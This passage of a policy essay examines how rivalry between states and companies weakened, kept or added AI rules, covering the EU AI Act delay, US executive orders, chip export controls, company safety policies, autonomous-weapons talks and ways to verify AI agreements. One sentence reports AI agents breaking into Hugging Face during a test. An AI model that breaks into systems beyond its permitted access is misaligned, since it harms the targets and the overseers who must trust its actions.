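| The Commission's AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Also supervises some systems built on them and AI in very large online platforms |

Some lawyers think the changes are minor. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act still requires too much and that Brussels has only delayed it. White & Case likewise tells businesses that they have more time to prepare but almost as much work to do.

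For some systems, though, the delay could last indefinitely. According to the official reasons for the law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the exemption for existing systems also covers new units of the same type and design if a company sold at least one before the deadline. Postponing the deadline gives companies 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

The recitals give three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and complying without them would have cost too much. The standards matter because a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies with the law. The record supports the first reason. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines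 in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026.

Late standards explain only part of the delay. The Commission had proposed that duties for uses such as hiring should apply six months after standards or similar guidance became available, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. The final law kept only the December 2027 date, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, that the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked for the same fixed dates that the law adopted. Parliament said it wanted to prevent legal uncertainty, and a fixed date does make planning easier for companies.

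Industry had been pressing for changes well before the Commission acted. DIGITALEUROPE, another trade association, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Lobbyists did not get everything they wanted. Telecommunications companies asked for the duties to begin a full year after the standards were ready, but the request was not met. The Commission wanted to move responsibility for staff training from companies to governments, but after consumer groups and data protection authorities objected, the final law left companies with a weaker duty.

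That duty had applied since February 2025, so an unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is wrong to claim that the EU did not roll back any rules already in force.

Foreign competition was one of the stated reasons for the effort to simplify EU rules. Niestadt traces it to a report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, which warned that too much regulation could hold back European companies "compared to other blocs". In the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026), member governments call simpler rules "key" to long-term competitiveness.

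The expected savings were small, however. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or about €1 per EU resident. Just over half of that would come from changing the training duty. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so it had little evidence that they would make Europe more competitive.

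American pressure also played some part. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) reports that the proposal was partly meant to head off criticism from large technology companies, and that the US government had opposed Europe's technology rules. Washington wanted fewer burdens on American companies selling in Europe, which is different from competing with Europe to host the same industry.

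The pattern of changes also differs from what regulatory competition predicts. The EU relaxed duties that mostly concern how people use AI in Europe. It kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models, who could more easily withhold their products, and strengthened the office that supervises them. This is probably because most leading developers are foreign, while European companies mainly use AI and would have paid to comply with the high-risk duties themselves. Because standards were late, the EU would probably have had to accept some delay even without rivals, but concern about competitiveness helps explain why it went further.

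The EU may yet loosen its data protection law too. The original package included changes that would let companies train AI on Europeans' personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announces that member governments agreed on their position on the data and privacy rules in October 2026, but Parliament and the Council still have to settle the final text.

### What happened in the United States

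President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on January 20, 2025. The 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days after revoking it, Trump issued a replacement to protect America's "global AI dominance". Abiri notes that the White House said the old requirements threatened American technological leadership.

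A week after Trump revoked the order, China's progress became the best-known justification for doing so. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model had proved Trump right, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But party politics explains the decision better than foreign competition does. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model's success can hardly have been the cause, and the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. In that passage, the party said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and it did not mention China.

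Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators, including Republicans, wanted states to remain free to protect children, artists and consumers. A second attempt, in a defence bill, failed in December.

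Trump responded that month with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. The order cited the race with America's adversaries. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and states kept regulating AI. California had passed its law on the most powerful models in September, and New York's governor signed a similar one later in December.

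New York's law had become much weaker by then. The legislature's original version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and forbade developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and the governor negotiated changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. California's rules spread to another state, as in the Brussels effect, but they replaced stricter rules rather than looser ones. Colorado also postponed a law against discriminatory AI from February to June 2026, mainly because of complaints about cost.

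Companies had their own reasons to support federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that state laws could "undermine" national security, and Google's call for one national framework. A single set of rules would save both companies money even if China had no AI industry. They may also have believed what they said about security, but we can't tell from their statements how much security mattered to them.

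### Rivalry that brought more state control

Competition has also led governments to add controls, mainly on exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for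 shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for most of those to American companies there.

Rivalry with China clearly caused this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule should prevent companies from getting around existing limits. A domestic scandal may explain the timing. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), also connects the rule to a "saga" around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

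In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced models, as part of a wider rule. Companies and allied governments protested against the wider rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The November rule formally repeals most of it, including the licence requirement for weights.

China proposed its own AI export controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public, such as open-source models, would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology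 would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Rivalry probably prompted the proposal, since China had little reason to restrict such exports when its models were far behind.

These controls determine who may have AI, but do little to determine how it behaves or whether its users can correct it. An American company can bring chips to its data centre in Malaysia under the November rule and use them to run thousands of unsupervised agents, while a Malaysian hospital that wants the same chips for a well-supervised diagnostic system needs a licence.

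Export controls can still help indirectly by giving American developers a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety. Governments could also require licence holders to test their systems or ensure that a person can stop them. The new American requirements instead depend on where a customer is headquartered, where the chips are going and how much computing power is involved.

### What companies promised

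The leading AI companies have safety policies that state which dangerous abilities they will test for and which safeguards they will apply. A company can rewrite its policy without a vote in parliament, so competition can weaken these policies faster than it can weaken laws.

Some AI companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic included a similar clause in its 2024 policy, reasoning that once another company had created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

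That reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, because if criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second unprotected model helps them only slightly more. But if the first company then repairs its model, the criminals can switch to the second. The repair achieves little until both companies have made it, and each may wait for the other. A mistake by one careless developer could therefore lower safeguards across the industry for a long time.

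Such clauses may also encourage a company to promise stricter safeguards, since it knows it won't have to keep them alone. If the company then announces an adjustment, the public and legislators at least learn that something has gone wrong.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to regular risk reports, but it commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors rushed ahead.

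Competition was thus a stated reason and very probably a cause, although Anthropic's closest competitors were American. Anthropic said it also weakened the promise because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help. It still slowed down in April and again after the summer's break-ins, even under the weaker promise.

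That autumn, METR tested another part of the policy, a threshold for rapid progress driven by AI that applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold because of the progress it expected, not the progress it had observed.

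Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be true, and a faster race is a real danger, but the redactions leave outsiders having to trust METR's judgement on a question that concerns everyone. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, news that a rival is close does not slow the race unless the rival's findings are shared too. Competitors learn from the redacted assessment that a rival is close, but not what it found. In this case, competition left the safety rule in place but made it harder for the public to check whether the company was following it.

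### Rules weakened, kept and added

The table lists the main changes since January 2025. Some rules govern how developers and users must behave, and others govern who may obtain the technology.

| Rule | What happened | Subject | Role of foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Weakened: revoked | Behaviour | Stated reason |
| OpenAI's safety policy | Weakened: may adjust to rivals | Behaviour | Possible cause, with domestic rivals |
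| Colorado's AI law | Weakened: postponed | Behaviour | Neither |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Weakened: made conditional | Behaviour | Possible cause, with domestic rivals |
| EU high-risk duties | Weakened: postponed | Behaviour | Stated reason, perhaps a partial cause |
| EU duty to train staff | Weakened: softened | Behaviour | Stated reason; cost mattered more |
| US licences for model weights | Weakened: repealed | Access | Neither; industry and allies objected |
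| EU duties for general-purpose models | Kept | Behaviour | No change to explain |
| US states' power to regulate AI | Kept | Behaviour | Stated reason for trying to remove it |
| California's law on powerful models | Added | Behaviour | Neither |
| New York's law on powerful models | Added, after cuts | Behaviour | Neither |
| China's guidelines on agents | Added | Behaviour | No clear role |
| EU ban on abusive sexual images | Added | Behaviour | Neither |
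| EU AI Office's wider powers | Added | Behaviour | Neither |
| US limits on remote access to chips | Added | Access | Cause |
| China's AI export controls | Proposed | Access | Probable cause |

Governments and companies weakened seven rules, kept two, and added or proposed seven. Competition has therefore not caused a general collapse of AI rules. Rivalry between states was the clear or probable cause of only two changes, and both restrict who can obtain AI. Where governments weakened rules on behaviour, rivalry was usually one reason among several.

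The totals are a poor measure of how much protection people gained or lost, because the rules differ so much in importance. The EU's high-risk duties cover decisions about jobs, loans and policing for about 450 million people, while California's law directly binds only a few developers. A count of changes also misses rules that governments never passed, even when regulatory competition was the reason. For example, Abiri reports that Britain delayed a comprehensive AI bill because ministers worried that strict rules would scare off investment.

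The EU's new deadline offers a clearer test of whether rules survive competitive pressure. If the remaining standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones its high-risk duties again, late standards will not explain the delay, and competitive pressure will be a much more likely cause.

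## Whether rivals can make agreements and check them

A government can more easily keep a burdensome AI rule if its rivals keep the same one, but it needs a way to know whether they do. In the models of Roussel and of Fudenberg and Koh, rivals that would rather pause may race anyway because neither can count on the other to stop. By December 2026 the United States and China had talked about keeping people involved in military decisions, and 128 countries had agreed to work on a text about autonomous weapons, but neither process included a way for anyone to check on a rival.

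### Why arms control succeeds or fails

Rivals can limit a weapon if both would be safer without it and each can catch the other cheating in time to respond. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy attack. Sometimes any access that would reveal cheating would also reveal too much to be safe. The two sides then keep arming, although both would save money by stopping.

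After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to visit Iraq's military sites to find out whether it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Saddam Hussein's government suspected them of helping the United States to choose targets, and American intelligence did use the inspections for spying. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, although it had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991.

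The ban on chemical weapons has worked fairly well. They do little against soldiers with masks and protective suits, so the major powers gave up little when they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Inspectors can count shells and take samples, and a factory may cover unrelated equipment before they enter. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed that all the stocks declared by member countries had been destroyed. However, Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors established what it had done, but Russia's veto in the UN Security Council protected it from punishment.

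The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Other members spent years designing an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating, since vaccine and weapons laboratories use much the same equipment, and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence.

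Nuclear limits have worked best when they covered things that are easy to count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could photograph from space. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. But good verification could not keep the treaty going once Russia no longer wanted it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

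### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, which can add a protocol for each type of weapon. In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains. The experts were to write possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

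The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a series of drafts. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would forbid armed forces to attack civilians with autonomous weapons or to use any whose effects they cannot limit as the law of war requires. It would also bar states from making, buying or stockpiling autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and developing countermeasures. For all other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

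That requirement had weakened. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without such control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the newer draft did not make clear that a lack of control justified a ban. An army could not have used a drone that nobody could control under the older wording, but under the newer one it could argue that a commander's judgement before launch was enough in that context.

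Human Rights Watch also complained that the chair had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A similar requirement returned, at least for a while, in the August 2026 draft, according to a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026).

### Who wanted negotiations

Support for turning the draft into an agreement grew quickly. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, counted 46 states in favour of negotiating on that basis at the end of 2025 and 76 by September 4, 2026. Seventy of those were parties to the CCW, a majority of the treaty's parties. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to ask the CCW to begin negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).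 The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The resolution called only for "an instrument", so some of the 163 may have wanted no more than guidelines.

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and says the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In March it rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). This wording resembles the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgement. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who thought the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States also formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft.

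Russia likewise argues that existing law is enough and that any rules must take account of countries' defence needs (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). In September, both countries proposed late deletions from the draft. The experts then adopted a report that did not fully reflect their progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

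Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that China and Ukraine both supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China's support may mean less than it seems, because in 2018 it defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that only those impossible to switch off once started could count, and hardly any army would want such a weapon. Ukraine's willingness is more surprising, because it relies on drones to fight Russia. But its pilots usually pick the target before the software takes over, so a rule requiring people to choose targets might not restrict it much.

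Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that several American allies also resisted binding rules, including Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Bot Mutiny puts France and Germany in the same group, but Stanciuc reports that France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts and that Germany backed an "international instrument".

### The night "negotiate" became "elaborate"

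The CCW's members began meeting on November 16, 2026, to decide what should follow the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed two years. The United States suggested five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

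Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, which also saw a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). It kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations got around its veto by continuing informally. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the proposal then shrank:

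| Time | What the proposal asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either negotiate a protocol or merely "consider and formulate" an instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
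| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate is said to have had no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat explained afterwards that countries that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. The negotiators announced that the experts will meet for two more years, draft an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding.

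Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and its account is partly based on conversations in the corridors. Other reports agree that Russia led the resistance. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, while the Americans were looking for a compromise.

The loss of the other words mattered more than the change of verb. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the Geneva experts have agreed only that they are working on an "instrument" and could spend both years arguing about what it is.

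### The consensus rule and the ways around it

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Consensus has the advantage that any new rule starts with the consent of the strongest military powers, but it produces few new rules. CCW members last agreed to restrict a weapon in the 1990s, and their latest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.

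A protocol would have bound only the countries that joined it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. But it still had a reason to block the negotiations, because other countries could have judged Russia's weapons by the treaty's standard even if Russia rejected it.

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate it outside the CCW. In 1996, after CCW members had agreed to only weak limits on landmines, Canada invited willing countries to write a ban, and they finished it the following year. Norway later led a similar effort on cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in earlier disarmament treaties, told the Guardian that countries can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

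The countries with the most weapons tend not to join treaties that ban them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. The ban still led most other countries to stop making landmines. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew. All five border Russia and did not want to give up a weapon that Russia uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose the same members for the same reason.

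### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks, although very little of it is in writing.

| Meeting | Form | What Washington reported | What Beijing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Separate summaries, no signed text | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Separate announcements | A channel for AI incidents, faster work on military crisis communications and a dialogue on AI | The incident channel and the work on crisis communications |
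| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken remarks on military decisions | People should be involved in military decisions made with AI | AI should stay "always under human control" |

Presidents Biden and Xi gave up little by making the 2024 statement because neither side wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement covers the decision to fire but not the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes to decide may depend heavily on that software.

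At the Washington summit, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). They still agreed on the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

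Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on November 20. According to Voice of America, it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump said only that the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". China's phrase about human control is much broader than Bessent's account and does not mention the armed forces. The two governments may have understood the conversation the same way, but nothing they have published shows this.

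### What "major military actions" leaves open

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. The broadest was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

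Suppose a general approves an attack on the air defences of a province. Over the next two days, software picks 400 radars and missile launchers and destroys them without further human approval. The operation satisfies the third version because a person launched it, but it breaks the first because nobody was involved in the 400 later decisions. It breaks the second only if each strike, rather than just the campaign as a whole, counts as a major action.

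"Major" and "involved" are equally vague. None of the versions defines "major" by deaths, targets or territory. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might qualify even if it kills nobody directly. A fleet's automatic defences might destroy 50 aircraft in a few minutes without anyone launching an operation.

As Treasury secretary, Bessent also has no authority over the armed forces. The understanding would carry more weight if it appeared in the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons and in an equivalent document published by China.

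### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

An agreement on developing AI might cap the computing power used for training or require safety tests above a certain size. Inspectors could combine several ways of checking it:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting data centres | Large sites, from their size, heat and power use | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Major powers can do it now |
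| Counting chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Smuggled chips and those from undeclared factories | Makers keep records, but rivals share no register |
| Checking training runs | Declared runs that were larger than reported or used for something else | Work on hidden chips, and better algorithms | Research stage |
| Inspections | Undeclared equipment and skipped safety tests at known sites | Unknown sites, and evidence removed before a visit | Some companies have agreed to admit evaluators, but not a rival state's |
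| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal teams | Possible now, but much riskier in China |

Large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 32,000 such chips for three months and use about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take almost eight years. Satellites can help to enforce a cap on training today, but newer chips and better algorithms reduce the number of chips and the time needed, so enforcement may require much closer inspection later.

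Counting chips is feasible as long as only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but smuggling and China's own supply chain would complicate it. A chip register would require Beijing to open its factories' records and Washington to open those of Nvidia and its suppliers.

Counting cannot show what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to find out:

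1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, including the data and the intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the record.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to make sure the record is genuine.

Inspectors do not have to see everything if they sample at random. If 5% of the fingerprints came from forbidden work, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors could also use a secure computer inside the data centre to compare the records and report only whether they matched. This would reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

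The method needs chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and each government would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed. Repeating the same calculation also gives slightly different results, which inspectors must distinguish from cheating. Models now learn partly by practising tasks. This looks much like ordinary use, so a developer could disguise some training as work for customers.

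In-person inspections carry the greatest risk of exposing secrets. A visitor who saw a sensitive part of a missile might learn something about its design, but one who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole product. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators they trust, but neither company is likely to admit a Chinese official.

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that satellites cannot detect. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. California law protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, while in China someone who gave state secrets to foreigners could face life in prison or execution. Relying on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating, so the US government would be right to want other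 checks.

Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write both legal briefs and phishing emails. This is a good objection to an agreement about how people use models, but a much weaker one to a limit on very large training runs, because inspectors can detect those runs without knowing how anyone will use the resulting model.

### Why a weapon's software is harder to check

A drone that needs a person to choose its target can look exactly like one that chooses its own. Both may have the same camera, engine and cheap processor, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. An inspector who read the code would not know whether the drone was still running it the next day.

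Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a weapon is difficult to distinguish from civilian technology and that technology is widespread. AI chips are civilian products too, but the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them in buildings that satellites can see. The software a drone uses to follow a moving vehicle, however, runs on equipment hobbyists can buy. Showing the code to an inspector would also be dangerous, because an enemy who knew how the drone recognised a tank could design a decoy to fool it.

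Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record the evidence its operator saw and the order the operator gave. The army would keep the record secret but immediately publish a fingerprint of it, so that others could detect any later change. If investigators suspected that a machine had chosen a target, they could ask to see that one record.

This would make it risky to lie about a particular attack. But a state could deny that the drone was its own, or publish nothing and blame the fighting for the missing record. Even a genuine record might show only that someone had pressed "approve" after 20 seconds. Governments could more easily check a ban on a whole class of weapon with a distinctive shape or size, but such a ban would also cover versions under close human control.

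### Agreements within reach

The easiest next step would be to write down what Bessent described and define what counts as a major military action. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written promise would help even without inspections, if each government put it into orders to its own armed forces. The other nuclear powers could also join the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and most would give up little by doing so.

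The incident channel is feasible too, because both sides gain when an accident is not mistaken for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Each navy could see whether the other was keeping those rules. But a channel does not help if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

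Exchanging lists of large data centres would be more ambitious. Each government could check much of the other's list by satellite, and the lists would give inspectors a starting point if the two countries later agreed to limit training. A joint moratorium on superintelligence would need far more, including trustworthy chips and access that neither side has offered. In the same interview, Bessent called a lasting American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as that is American policy, states that fear a rival's project will have to rely on spying and perhaps the threat of sabotage.

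Countries that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could make one among themselves, but a treaty that also binds Russia and the United States does not look feasible soon, since both resisted even negotiating it.

Any of these agreements would prove its worth if a government did something because of it that it would otherwise have avoided. The government might report an accident at its own AI company before its rival noticed, withdraw a weapon that did not meet the definition, or answer an accusation by producing records. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test than a summit, because each side would have the most to gain from breaking its word. A lack of reported violations would prove very little, since the Biological Weapons Convention went years without a proven violation while the Soviet Union was breaking it on an industrial scale.
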